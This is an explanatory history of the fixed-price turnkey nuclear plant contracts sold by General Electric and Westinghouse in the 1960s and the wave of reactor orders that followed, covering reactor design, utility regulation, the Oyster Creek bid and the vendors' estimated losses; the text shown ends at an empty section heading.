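# Turnkey reactor contracts and the 1960s boom in American nuclear orders

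## What the utilities were buying, and from whom

Between late 1962 and mid-1966, two American manufacturers, General Electric and Westinghouse, sold electric utilities about a dozen complete nuclear power stations at fixed prices and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. In 1966 and 1967, utilities ordered about fifty more reactors, mostly without a fixed price and at several times the size of any plant then running. Many of these later plants cost two or three times what their owners had expected.

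Historians and economists still disagree about why the vendors (the companies that design and sell reactors) sold below cost and why utilities kept ordering after fixed prices ended. They also disagree about what drove up the cost of later plants and whether safety suffered in the rush. A newer dispute is whether the companies now competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems resemble the reactor vendors of the 1960s.

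### How a light-water reactor makes electricity

A nuclear power station, like a coal-fired one, boils water to make steam, which spins a turbine that drives a generator. The difference, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains, is that the heat in a nuclear plant comes from fuel rods. Inside the rods, neutrons split the nuclei of uranium atoms, a process called fission, which releases heat and more neutrons. Only one form of uranium, uranium-235, splits readily enough for this purpose. It makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, but a light-water reactor needs about 3 percent, so the uranium must first be enriched. In the 1960s the federal government owned all US enrichment plants.

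Nearly every reactor in the boom was a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water both as a coolant, to carry heat away from the fuel, and as a moderator, to slow the neutrons and make fission more efficient. Engineers had tried other combinations of coolant and moderator, such as liquid sodium and graphite. By 1962, light water had emerged as the most immediately promising type, according to *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, by the Caltech economists Montgomery and Quirk (1978).

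The light-water reactor came in two designs. In a pressurized-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water around the fuel from boiling. This hot water passes through a steam generator, where it boils water in a separate loop to make steam for the turbine. A boiling-water reactor has a single loop, in which water boils in the reactor and the steam goes straight to the turbine. This design needs no steam generator, but its turbine needs radiation shielding because the steam comes from the reactor core. General Electric chose the boiling-water design, and the other vendors chose pressurized water. The two designs also had different safety systems, so experience with one carried over only partly to the other.

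### The parts of a plant and who built them

The reactor and the equipment that makes the steam are together called the nuclear steam supply system. It includes the pressure vessel (the huge container that holds the fuel), the pipes and pumps, and the control and safety systems. The vendor designed the system, bought many of the components from subcontractors, and was responsible to the customer for all of it.

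Utilities bought the turbine and generator separately. These resembled the ones in a coal plant but were larger and turned more slowly. In a plant of 1,000 megawatts (MW, used throughout for electrical output), the two together weighed about 5,000 tons. By the early 1960s only General Electric and Westinghouse still made turbine-generators in the United States.

The rest of the work, called the "balance of plant", included preparing the site, designing the buildings, installing the electrical equipment, handling licensing paperwork and starting up the plant. Utilities usually hired an architect-engineering firm for design and a construction firm for building, and some firms did both. The most important structure was the containment, a steel or concrete shell around the reactor that must hold in radioactive material after an accident. NRC diagrams show walls three to five feet thick. The firms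 responsible for the balance of plant often subcontracted the containment, but its designers had to cooperate closely with the reactor vendor.

Under the usual arrangement, a utility bought a nuclear steam supply system from one company, bought a turbine from the same company or its rival, and paid other firms to build the rest of the plant. If wages rose or the work ran late, the utility bore most of the extra cost.

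A turnkey contract moved that burden to the vendor, which designed and built the whole plant, obtained the licences, tested the reactor and handed it over ready to run, so that the utility had only to "turn the key". *The turnkey era in nuclear power* (Burness, Montgomery and Quirk, 1979) defines the term by these responsibilities and adds that vendors offered such contracts at fixed prices. The fixed price made the contracts costly to the sellers. Montgomery and Quirk note that the typical contract left out the interest a utility paid on borrowed money during construction. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, General Electric's best-known turnkey plant, the price could also rise with inflation, according to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), a history by three Department of Energy historians. Still, the utility knew roughly what it would pay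 before anyone had built a plant of that size.

General Electric and Westinghouse were well placed to sell on these terms because each already made both the reactor and the turbine. They hired subcontractors for the rest of the plant, where they had the least direct control over costs.

### The four vendors

Both leaders had learned to build reactors on government contracts. In 1946 the US Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover to study reactors for submarines, and he persuaded the president of Westinghouse to enter the field. By 1948 the company was running the Bettis laboratory in Pittsburgh for the government, and in 1954 the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea with a Westinghouse pressurized-water reactor. Westinghouse then adapted the design to generate electricity, first at Shippingport in Pennsylvania and then at the Yankee plant in Massachusetts, which reached its full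 power of 140 MW in 1961. Yankee cost 20 percent less than the original estimate, according to *Containing the Atom*, NRC historian Walker's book and the main history of reactor regulation in this period.

General Electric had started earlier, in 1946, when it began operating the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that made plutonium for weapons. In the 1950s it developed the boiling-water design, drawing heavily on research at Argonne, a government laboratory whose scientists had shown that sending steam directly from the reactor to the turbine would not seriously contaminate the turbine. Its 180 MW Dresden plant near Chicago, completed in 1959, was the country's first privately owned commercial reactor to supply power. By then the company had 14,000 people working on nuclear projects, more than any other American firm.

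Babcock and Wilcox and Combustion Engineering were boiler makers that entered the nuclear field by making components for naval reactors. Babcock and Wilcox supplied the reactor for Indian Point, which opened near New York City in 1962. Combustion Engineering did not sell a commercial reactor until 1966. Both had fewer resources than the two leaders, which had taken 77 percent of all orders by 1968.

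### Dear to build, cheap to fuel

A nuclear plant cost considerably more to build than a coal plant of the same size, because of the reactor, its safety systems and the containment, but its fuel cost much less. A utility comparing the two therefore had to ask whether decades of fuel savings would repay the extra construction cost.

The usual measure of that initial spending is capital cost per kilowatt, the cost of building the plant divided by its electrical capacity. Coal plants in the early 1960s cost roughly $110 to $160 per kilowatt, by Montgomery and Quirk's figures. Suppose a nuclear plant cost $50 per kilowatt more, and interest, depreciation and profit came to 14 percent of the investment each year. The extra charge would be $7 a year for every kilowatt. If the plant ran for 7,000 hours a year, that would add a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, and the plant would have to save at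 least that much on fuel and other running costs to break even. If it ran for only 3,500 hours, the extra cost per kilowatt-hour would double.

The arithmetic is hypothetical, but it helps explain several features of the market. Nuclear plants made sense only for base load, the demand that persists day and night, because an idle plant wasted the money already spent on building it. They therefore competed with the most efficient coal plants a utility could buy. They were most competitive where coal and oil were expensive, chiefly in the Northeast and California. Vendors also had a strong reason to make them bigger, since a 600 MW plant does not need twice the land, control rooms and foundations of a 300 MW plant. Utilities had been cutting the cost of coal-fired power for decades by building larger plants.

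Utilities comparing nuclear with coal could predict fuel costs fairly well, but not the cost of building a large nuclear plant, because nobody had built one. They had long experience with coal but only extrapolated estimates for nuclear, so a vendor willing to guarantee the price removed the biggest unknown in the calculation.

### How a utility earned its money

Most American electricity came from private companies, and about 200 of them controlled three quarters of the country's generating capacity in 1967. Each had a monopoly in its region, and in return a public commission, usually a state one, controlled its prices. Private monopolies still provide about 70 percent of American electricity, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025).

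Under this kind of regulation, a commission sets prices to bring in enough revenue to cover the utility's costs and a return on its investment. In simplified form:

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return)

A utility's rate base is the capital it has invested to serve its customers, minus depreciation, counting only spending the regulator accepts as prudent. The Regulatory Reserves Network's *Rate Base Overview* (2025), a training document for consumer advocates, traces the principle that investors deserve a "fair return" on this property to a Supreme Court ruling on railroads.

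Regulators treat spending on fuel and power stations differently. If a utility spends $10 million on coal, it may recover only that amount from its customers. If it spends $100 million on a power station and the commission allows a 6 percent return, it recovers the cost gradually through depreciation and also earns $6 million in the first year for its lenders and shareholders. A plant that is expensive to build but cheap to fuel therefore increases the profit a utility may earn, if the regulator approves the investment.

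Companies in this position did not rush into nuclear power in the 1950s. They were likely to recover their costs, but recovery was not automatic. According to Jamison's *Rate of Return*, a regulator typically reviews prices after a utility complains that its return has fallen too low, and asks whether the company spent prudently and whether the assets are in use. A utility whose plant was finished late or worked badly might have to argue to recover its costs.

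Walker describes utility executives as strongly averse to risk. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 percent a year since early in the century, doubling roughly every decade, and the industry had met it with gradual improvements to familiar machines. Executives saw a reactor as a new way to boil water, and they already had cheaper and better-tested ways. Only about seventy utilities were large enough to consider ordering a big nuclear plant, and most of them waited.

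### The government's two roles

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was in charge of the technology. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards. The AEC also continued to make nuclear weapons. Mazuzan and Walker's earlier NRC history, *Controlling the Atom*, concludes that the AEC clearly put promotion first in allocating its time and money. In 1964, 339 of the agency's roughly 7,000 staff worked on regulation.

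The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) gave the AEC a second opinion on safety. Its members were experts from outside the agency, mostly from universities and laboratories. From 1957, the law required the committee to review every reactor application and the AEC to publish the committee's advice.

A utility needed a construction permit to build a plant and, later, a separate licence to operate it. For the permit, the AEC required "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely but not a complete design, so construction could start while technical questions remained open.

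### The market in 1962

The AEC had tried to start a market with subsidies. From 1955 it offered to do research for companies that would build demonstration plants, to help pay for further research, and to waive for seven years its charges for the use of government-owned fuel. By Montgomery and Quirk's count, utilities ordered five reactors in 1955 and eight over the next four years, most of them prototypes of less than 100 MW. They ordered none in 1960 and one each in 1961 and 1962.

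Six sizeable plants were running by late 1962, the largest of them about 265 MW. Holl and colleagues report that most had performed better than expected, but none could compete with coal on cost. It was also still unclear what a plant should cost, since Yankee had come in under its estimate and Dresden had gone far over. Time's *Industry Asks More Government Help to Speed Program*, written while Dresden was under construction, put the overrun at about $20 million on a price of $45 million and forecast that General Electric would be $80 million out of pocket on its nuclear work by the time it finished. One reactor builder told the magazine that there was "no money in atomic energy". General Electric believed it could learn to produce competitive power by building three large plants in a row, but it had no plans to build them.

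In November 1962 the AEC told President Kennedy that nuclear power was "on the threshold of being competitive" in the regions where fuel cost most, and that it might supply half of the country's generating capacity by 2000. Kennedy released the report without endorsing it, and White House advisers thought it read like promotion. The report contained little evidence on cost, and reactor orders gave its claims little support. Utilities would not take the financial risk of larger plants on their own, and the AEC had shown little interest in subsidising plants of commercial size.

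Congress partly broke the deadlock. In 1962 its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC and had long complained that the agency moved too slowly, earmarked $20 million to help design and develop commercial-size light-water plants. Westinghouse found utilities to take the money that winter. General Electric's most recent order, from 1961, was for a plant at Bodega Bay on the California coast, and local opposition threatened that project.

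## Prices and orders from 1962 to 1968

Westinghouse made the first two sales. In December 1962 Connecticut Yankee, a company several utilities had formed, signed a contract for a 550 MW reactor at Haddam Neck, more than twice the size of any then running. The following month Southern California Edison announced a 375 MW plant at San Onofre, on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego. Both projects drew on the $20 million Congress had earmarked, and they were the last light-water plants to receive government money of this kind.

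Westinghouse sold both plants on turnkey terms. Montgomery and Quirk put the price at around $180 per kilowatt after the subsidy, $20 to $70 more than a coal plant, which cost $110 to $160. At the 14 percent annual charge and 7,000 running hours of the earlier example, the difference would add 0.04 to 0.14 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. Cheaper fuel would offset part of this, but Walker notes in *Containing the Atom* (1992) that nobody expected either plant to match the cost of fossil fuel in its region. The two orders still made other utilities more interested in nuclear power, and they put Westinghouse ahead of General Electric.

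### The bidding for Oyster Creek

In 1963, Jersey Central Power and Light wanted a large new plant. General Electric bid against Westinghouse and the suppliers of conventional plants. In July, Time magazine reported that the contract was "almost a must" for General Electric.

General Electric won the contract with a turnkey offer to build a 515 MW plant near Toms River, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. According to Walker, the company expected to lose money at that price but hoped to attract more customers by showing that a nuclear plant could produce electricity more cheaply than a conventional one.

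Jersey Central's parent company, General Public Utilities, announced the order on 12 December 1963. President Johnson responded that "the long promised day of economical nuclear power is close at hand", as Gordon (2023) recounts in *General Public Utilities Announces Plans for a Commercial Nuclear Reactor*. The parent company's president told Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the AEC, that the bid suggested fossil-fuel plants were no longer economic to build on the Eastern seaboard. Seaborg then described the order to Johnson as an "economic breakthrough".

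Early in 1964 the utility published the calculations behind its choice. It had compared the nuclear plant with two coal plants, one at Oyster Creek itself and one beside a mine in western Pennsylvania. The plant at the mine would avoid the cost of hauling coal but would have to send its electricity much further. The nuclear plant had the lowest projected annual cost of the three, and Walker calls this the first time nuclear power was estimated to cost less than fossil fuel. Looking back on the order at the end of the decade, the magazine Resources gave the expected lifetime generating cost as under 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

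Jersey Central's forecast covered decades of operation, but General Electric's fixed price guaranteed only the construction cost. The utility still had to assume how much of the time the plant would run and what it would cost to maintain. Philip Sporn, a retired utility president whom the Joint Committee asked for an assessment, doubted that the order was a major breakthrough.

The plant received no direct subsidy from the AEC, unlike Connecticut Yankee and San Onofre. However, Resources points out that the terms on which the government leased nuclear fuel and enriched uranium may have contained a hidden subsidy.

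### What the Oyster Creek figures cover

Dividing $66 million by 515 MW gives $128 per kilowatt. Montgomery and Quirk give $132 without showing the calculation. Either $66 million for 500 MW or $68 million for 515 MW would produce that figure. The two figures differ by only 3 percent, and both fall within the range for coal plants. A utility that could build a nuclear plant for the price of a coal plant would keep nearly all the savings on fuel.

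The price was also more than a quarter below the figure of about $180 that Westinghouse's customers had agreed to pay a year earlier. Oyster Creek was slightly smaller than Connecticut Yankee, so greater size cannot explain the drop in price between them.

The price per kilowatt depended on whether a utility counted the output General Electric had promised or the output the plant might eventually reach, and that choice made more difference than the gap between $128 and $132. General Electric guaranteed 540 MW gross, which includes the power the plant itself uses, but designed the plant to be capable of 670 MW, according to *Construction of Oyster Creek Nuclear Reactor*. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* lists it as a 650 MW plant. At that capacity, $66 million comes to $102 per kilowatt.

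Gordon gives a contract price of $76.6 million, or $149 per kilowatt at 515 MW, but does not itemise it. This report uses the $66 million given by both Walker and Invention & Technology.

The higher numbers that appeared after 1969 measure what Jersey Central reported as the cost of the finished plant. Montgomery and Quirk found three versions:

- $83 million in the AEC's regular listings of nuclear plants, or $157 per kilowatt at 530 MW
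- $89.9 million in the records of the Federal Power Commission, or $163 per kilowatt at 550 MW
- $91 million in a study of plant costs that the AEC published in 1974

Utilities reported to the Federal Power Commission on a standard basis, so Montgomery and Quirk trust the commission's records most. The AEC's listings mixed figures from utilities with estimates by its own staff. The total cost of any plant kept rising after it opened, as the owner added equipment.

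Interest, inflation and other factors could have raised the cost from $66 million to about $90 million. Resources notes that because the plant was more than two years late, the utility also paid charges for longer on an investment that was earning nothing. Montgomery and Quirk do not divide the increase among these causes. None of the three figures shows what General Electric spent, which the AEC's 1974 study estimated at $170 million.

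Oyster Creek cost its owner $163 per kilowatt, compared with $153 for Connecticut Yankee, according to the Federal Power Commission. Connecticut Yankee was helped by a subsidy, and its capacity had grown to 600 MW by the time it opened.

### Coal companies cut their prices

Westinghouse answered with turnkey offers. For the next two and a half years both companies, along with smaller manufacturers such as General Atomics and Allis-Chalmers, offered whole plants at or near the Oyster Creek price. Few utilities accepted at first. Montgomery and Quirk record no orders for nuclear steam supply systems in 1964 and seven in 1965. They also report that utilities announced two units in 1964 and six in 1965, so the timing depends on whether one counts orders or announcements.

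One reason for the delay was cheaper coal. When a utility was considering a reactor, coal companies often offered it a large discount on fuel for the proposed plant. Some instead cut the price of coal for the utility's existing plants, which Walker notes could lower the cost of its whole system. A reactor vendor then had to beat both its nuclear rival and the new coal price. A utility could therefore profit from the Oyster Creek price without ever ordering a reactor. Some utilities asked for reactor bids only to bargain with their coal suppliers, according to Invention & Technology.

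The discounts stopped in 1965. Demand for electricity was growing so fast that coal companies could sell more without cutting prices, and the cost of coal and of transporting it had begun to rise slowly. Nuclear fuel looked likely to become cheaper. Congress had allowed private companies to own it in August 1964, and fuel makers soon agreed to supply uranium after 1970 for as little as $4.50 a pound, compared with the government price of $8.

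Other changes helped the sellers of large plants. Utilities were linking their networks, so a company could sell surplus capacity to its neighbours. In November 1965 a failure in one part of a linked network blacked out much of the Northeast, which gave utilities a reason to build more reserve capacity. Concern about air pollution was also growing, and coal plants were an obvious target.

That same month the president of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, said that nuclear power was "a developed, mature industry". By Montgomery and Quirk's count, the country had nine commercial reactors at the end of the year, with a combined capacity of 902 MW.

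### The end of turnkey sales

In June 1966 General Electric announced that it would stop selling turnkey plants in the United States and return to selling nuclear steam supply systems. It continued to offer turnkey contracts abroad. Westinghouse stopped at about the same time but did not formally announce it until 1971. By then both companies' losses on these contracts had only begun to emerge.

Montgomery and Quirk generally follow Mooz's 1976 list of 13 turnkey plants. The table lists them by year of order, with each plant's capacity in MW when it opened.

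| Year of order | General Electric | Westinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | – | Connecticut Yankee (600) |
| 1963 | Oyster Creek (550) | San Onofre 1 (450) |
| 1964 | – | – |
| 1965 | Dresden 2 (810), Millstone 1 (662) | Ginna (517) |
| 1966 | Dresden 3 (810), Quad Cities 1 and 2 (1,657 together), Monticello (569) | Robinson 2 (769), Point Beach 1 (524) |
| 1967 | – | Point Beach 2 (524) |

Nine of the 13 turnkey orders date from 1965 and 1966, well after the Oyster Creek announcement. The last, Point Beach 2, does not fit the usual account, in which turnkey sales ended in mid-1966. Montgomery and Quirk also give that end date, yet they list Point Beach 2 as a turnkey order from 1967. Westinghouse was already building the plant's first unit on the same terms.

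Other authors give different totals. Walker reports 12 plants in the three years after Oyster Creek, which he treats as the first turnkey contract. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the Department of Energy, counts 14 and explains that some lists include only 13 because one contract capped the price instead of fixing it.

The disputed plant is probably Indian Point 2, near New York City. The AEC's 1974 study counts it as a turnkey plant but omits Connecticut Yankee, so its total is also 13. Adding Indian Point 2 to Mooz's list gives 14. Removing the two subsidised Westinghouse plants leaves 12, which would match Walker's total if he includes Oyster Creek. A government list of 25 uses a much broader definition that includes small development reactors such as Yankee and the first Dresden unit.

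After June 1966, utilities had to bear the risk of construction costs themselves, but General Electric and Westinghouse still sold nuclear fuel at fixed prices. For some plants, including Oyster Creek, General Electric guaranteed the price of fuel for as long as 12 years of operation. General Electric generally protected itself against a rise in the market price by buying uranium in advance, but Westinghouse mostly did not.

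### Browns Ferry

The most influential order since Oyster Creek came in the same month that General Electric withdrew its turnkey offer. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that supplied electricity to a region of about 5.7 million people, announced that it would build a nuclear plant at Browns Ferry in northern Alabama. It ordered two General Electric boiling-water reactors of 1,065 MW each, about twice the capacity of Oyster Creek. They were the most powerful boiling-water reactors yet ordered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TVA Prepares to Write Final Nuclear Chapters*. TVA planned to have one running in 1970 and the other in 1971.

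The choice surprised the industry because TVA could buy coal at exceptionally low prices. Oyster Creek had shown only that a reactor might compete on the East Coast, where coal was expensive. Unlike the private utilities that had bought most reactors so far, TVA had no shareholders, and the law required it to sell power at the lowest possible rates. In a newspaper statement reprinted in TVA's *Nuclear White Paper*, its chairman, Aubrey Wagner, said that a nuclear plant was the best way to guarantee a supply of "low-cost electric energy". *Fortune* headlined its account "An Atomic Bomb in the Land of Coal" and reported that nuclear power had won on equal terms.

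Browns Ferry was not a turnkey plant. Gillespie and colleagues found that TVA was one of the few utilities that took a large part in designing and building their own reactors. It therefore had less need of a vendor to manage the project. General Electric did guarantee the price of its fuel.

Wagner gave some idea of the expected cost on 28 June 1966, when he asked a Senate subcommittee to raise TVA's borrowing limit (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Revenue Bond Financing by the TVA*, 1966). Only $250 million of the $750 million limit remained uncommitted, and two units "just ordered" for 1970 and 1971 would take all of it. For 2,130 MW, that is $117 per kilowatt. This may not have been the full cost, since TVA paid for more than a third of its new construction out of revenue, but it is very close to the $116 per kilowatt estimate for Browns Ferry that Montgomery and Quirk record for January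 1967. TVA thus expected to pay less per kilowatt without a turnkey contract than Jersey Central had agreed to pay with one.

Construction began in May 1967, and a month later TVA added a third reactor of the same type.

### The orders of 1966 and 1967

Most of the 1966 orders came after June, and most were not turnkey. Sporn later called the rush a "bandwagon market". The yearly totals in the table below come from two sources, Montgomery and Quirk, and Walker, with both numbers given where they disagree. The vendors' orders and the nuclear share of capacity for 1965 to 1968 come from Walker. The last column shows Montgomery and Quirk's figures for the average cost per kilowatt that utilities expected for the plants ordered that year.

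| Year | Reactors ordered | General Electric | Westinghouse | Babcock and Wilcox | Combustion Engineering | Nuclear share of all capacity ordered | Expected cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 4 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1964 | 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1965 | 7 | 3 (43%) | 3 (43%) | 0 | 0 | 17% | $120 |
| 1966 | 20 or 21 | 9 (45%) | 6 (30%) | 3 (15%) | 2 (10%) | 36% | $125 |
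| 1967 | 31 | 8 (26%) | 13 (42%) | 5 (16%) | 5 (16%) | 49% | $150 |
| 1968 | 16 or 17 | 9 (53%) | 5 (29%) | 3 (18%) | 0 | 47% | $155 |
| 1969 | 8 | – | – | – | – | about 15% | $205 |

The seventh order of 1965 went to General Atomics for a gas-cooled reactor at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado. The 15 percent figure for 1969 comes from Resources and covers only the first nine months.

The counts differ only slightly. For 1966, Montgomery and Quirk list 21 orders in their table but give 20 in their text, as Walker does, and elsewhere mention 23 announcements. For 1967, they give 31 orders in the table, 30 in the text and 27 announcements. A utility might announce a plant in one year and sign for the reactor in another, which would move a few plants from one year's count to the other's. By any of these counts, utilities ordered about fifty reactors in two years. Invention & Technology puts their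 combined capacity at a little over 41,000 MW, an average of roughly 800 MW.

Few of these buyers had a fixed price for the whole plant. Montgomery and Quirk count six turnkey orders in 1966 and one in 1967, which leaves 43 orders from those years on ordinary terms. That is close to the 44 that Gillespie and colleagues count in the year and a half after turnkey sales ended.

Utilities did not at first expect plants to cost more without the guarantee. In January 1967, the average estimate for plants ordered in 1966 was $126 per kilowatt with a turnkey contract and $122 without one. Estimates for new orders rose by a fifth in 1967, but the number of orders still grew by about half.

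The two smaller vendors gained most from the move away from turnkey contracts. They had not sold turnkey plants, and they could now compete for orders for nuclear steam supply systems without taking responsibility for the rest of the station. Neither had sold a reactor in 1965, but together they took ten of the 31 orders in 1967. Westinghouse overtook General Electric that year. In 1968 it fell behind again, and Combustion Engineering, one of the two smaller vendors, sold nothing.

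Sources disagree more about when enthusiasm began to fade. By Walker's figures, the number of orders fell by almost half in 1968 but nuclear power's share of new capacity barely changed, which implies that utilities were ordering less generating equipment of every kind. Resources reports a sharper decline in that share, from more than 50 percent in 1967 to under 40 percent in 1968. Both put the peak in 1967, and the drop in 1969 was steep.

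Jersey Central was among the utilities that changed their plans. In August 1969 it put off a second reactor until 1976 and decided to build a 400 MW oil-fired plant first. Oyster Creek entered commercial service that December. By then American utilities had another 89 nuclear plants under construction or announced, with a total capacity of nearly 75,000 MW.

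## The view that below-cost prices created a false market

When utilities placed the orders of 1966 and 1967, hardly anyone outside General Electric and Westinghouse, the two leading vendors, knew what a large nuclear plant cost to build. Some blame the rush of orders on the turnkey prices. They argue that the two companies sold plants below cost, that utilities and the AEC took the prices as a guide to the cost, and that utilities then ordered plants they might have refused at the true figure. AIER, an American free-market think tank, gives a short version of this argument (2026). It says the guarantees set off a "bandwagon effect", and that when losses led the vendors to stop offering them, the risk passed to the plants' owners and their customers.

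### Sporn's objections to the Oyster Creek price

The argument began within months of the order, when Philip Sporn, the former president of American Electric Power, wrote an assessment for the Joint Committee. The committee printed it in *Nuclear Power Economics, Analysis and Comments, 1964*, with comments from the AEC and the industry.

As Walker summarises the paper, Sporn's main complaint was that General Electric had never built a plant this size and had extrapolated its price from smaller ones. Sporn also thought the price depended heavily on unusually fierce competition between General Electric and Westinghouse, which other utilities could not count on. A winning bid shows what a company will accept for one job, and a company trying to open a market may accept a loss. Finally, Sporn found the forecast of the plant's lifetime costs too optimistic.

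Resources' *Some Highlights of 1964 Energy* calculated that a conventional plant could match Oyster Creek's projected generating cost only with coal at just under $5 a ton. The magazine suggested that future historians might pick 1964 as the year nuclear energy became competitive. At the end of the decade, Resources wrote that people had doubted the Oyster Creek figure from the start because they suspected manufacturers of shading their prices to open a new market. The manufacturers later acknowledged that they had.

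General Electric soon extrapolated much further. In September 1964, it offered a 300 MW turnkey plant for $45.6 million and a 1,000 MW plant for $103 million, according to Wise's history of the company, *The Old GE, 1886-1986* (2024). That is $152 and $103 per kilowatt, respectively. The two prices imply that cost rises with capacity to the power of about 0.68, so doubling a plant's size adds only 60 percent to its cost. The company still had no results from a large nuclear plant to check this rule against.

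### How a price became a forecast

Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian gave the argument its fullest form in *Light Water: How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved* (1978). They pointed out that at the beginning of 1970 none of the plants from the bandwagon market was running in the United States, so beliefs about the economics of these reactors rested almost entirely on expectations. They wrote that many in government and industry failed for years to distinguish cost estimates from recorded costs.

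WISE International, an anti-nuclear network, reprints the central passages from Bupp and Derian. They wrote that early buyers "had to accept, more or less on faith, the seller's claims". Manufacturers then cited each new buyer as proof that the product was sound, which helped them find the next one. Officials cited the industry's cost analyses as proof that government research had succeeded, and the industry cited the officials to confirm its analyses. Bupp and Derian called this "a circular flow of mutually reinforcing assertion". They especially criticized the public agencies, which they thought had neither the means nor the motive to question the industry's claims and "could only sanctify" them.

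Some of this is documented. Seaborg called Oyster Creek a breakthrough after hearing much the same from its buyer. Montgomery and Quirk report that in November 1966 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed the government's Oak Ridge laboratory, said reactors ordered that year would produce electricity for 25 percent less than coal plants. In 1967 the AEC forecast 80,000 to 110,000 MW of nuclear capacity by 1980, more than double its forecast of five years earlier. A utility could take the new figure as independent support for nuclear power, although much of the increase probably reflected other utilities' recent orders.

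The mechanism also depends on a long delay between ordering a plant and learning its cost, and licensing records show that there was one. Montgomery and Quirk find that during 1966 and 1967 utilities appear to have based their estimates on turnkey quotations, even for plants they would build on ordinary terms. Construction of those plants started at least a year after the order. Plants whose owners applied for a permit in 1966 took an average of seven years and two months to reach commercial operation, so a utility that wanted to know what the typical plant of that year had cost would have had to wait until late 1973. From 1966 through 1972, American utilities ordered 150 reactors. Gillespie and colleagues likewise conclude that actual construction and operating costs became known only after utilities had ordered most of the plants they would ever build.

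Even the costs reported for the first completed plants were misleading. Most of the large reactors that opened between 1968 and 1971 were turnkey plants, and their owners reported what they had paid, which was far less than the vendors had spent. Connecticut Yankee and San Onofre appeared to have been finished on time and under budget. Plants completed in 1970 and 1971 had an average reported cost of about $125 per kilowatt, almost exactly what utilities had estimated in 1966, so anyone checking those estimates would have found them accurate.

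Two large plants that opened in 1969 offer some evidence that turnkey prices were below cost. By the Federal Power Commission's figures, Oyster Creek, built on turnkey terms, cost its owner $163 per kilowatt. The other plant, which was slightly larger at 620 MW and not built on turnkey terms, cost $262. A single pair of plants proves little, since sites and designs differ, but the gap is about what one would expect if the vendor had taken a large loss on Oyster Creek.

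Below-cost prices also distort histories of the period. Bupp and Derian calculated that plants opening in 1975 cost about three times as much, after inflation, as the early commercial plants of five years earlier. Montgomery and Quirk regard comparisons with reported costs from 1968 to 1971 as "next to worthless", because the turnkey discount makes the early plants look cheaper than they were. Unless a historian corrects for the discount, some of the apparent increase comes from the losses vendors absorbed on those plants.

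In a summary of their book reproduced in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, Bupp and Derian argue that public distrust, rather than cost, did most to end the nuclear dream. They contend that the way business and government managed the technology led citizens to associate it with things they distrusted in their societies. The pro-nuclear blogger who wrote the article objects that much of the early optimism was technically justified and that the book neglects how fossil fuel sellers fought back. But the coal companies' price cuts do not explain why the cost estimates were too low, because cheaper coal would have made nuclear plants harder to sell without making them more expensive to build.

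### What the vendors lost

The claim that vendors sold below cost rests partly on the vendors' own statements and partly on a later reconstruction. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Power plant capital costs, current trends and sensitivity to economic parameters* (WASH-1345, 1974) drew on a cost model developed by the engineering firm United Engineers. Montgomery and Quirk took an estimate of what each turnkey plant had cost the contractor from WASH-1345 and subtracted the cost the utility had reported. All figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

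| Plant | Utility's reported cost | Estimated cost to vendor | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General Electric** | | | |
| Oyster Creek | 91 | 170 | 79 |
| Dresden 2 and 3 | 230 | 413 | 183 |
| Millstone 1 | 97 | 182 | 85 |
| Quad Cities 1 and 2 | 250 | 448 | 198 |
| Monticello | 105 | 168 | 63 |
| *Total* | *773* | *1,381* | *608* |
| **Westinghouse** | | | |
| San Onofre 1 | 97 | 131 | 34 |
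| Connecticut Yankee | 92 | 149 | 57 |
| Ginna | 83 | 161 | 78 |
| Robinson 2 | 78 | 179 | 101 |
| Point Beach 1 and 2 | 128 | 329 | 201 |
| *Total* | *478* | *949* | *471* |
| **Both vendors** | **1,251** | **2,330** | **1,079** |

On these figures, the 13 units cost an average of about $276 per kilowatt of initial capacity, almost twice the $148 their owners reported.

Montgomery and Quirk call the losses "at best, educated guesses". The estimates came from a model rather than the vendors' accounts, and United Engineers' earlier cost estimates for the AEC had not been especially accurate. The subtraction is also rough, because a utility's reported cost is not the same as the price the vendor received. At Oyster Creek the contract price was $66 million, so General Electric would have lost $104 million if it had borne the whole $170 million cost. But according to WASH-1345, interest made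 up about 17 percent of a nuclear plant's cost, and the utility normally paid it. Without that interest, the vendor's cost would be $141 million and its loss $75 million, close to the $79 million in the table.

The total has some outside support. Mooz corresponded with executives at both companies, and their letters pointed to combined losses of around $1 billion. Wise gives the same figure. Walker says only that the losses ran into the hundreds of millions. If the estimate for General Electric is right, its turnkey losses were nearly twice the whole company's 1970 profit of $329 million.

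Westinghouse had its best results on its early orders, which should have had the worst if the company had lost money mainly because it was learning on its first plants. Connecticut Yankee and San Onofre, both ordered before Oyster Creek, cost an estimated 62 percent and 35 percent more, respectively, than their owners reported. Ginna, from 1965, cost nearly twice the reported figure, Robinson about 2.3 times, and Point Beach, the last of the series, almost 2.6 times. Westinghouse had priced its first two plants before General Electric cut the going rate by more than a quarter, so a price war could explain much of the difference. But the later plants were also built during years of faster inflation, and the two effects cannot be separated from the table's figures.

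### What the vendors said about it

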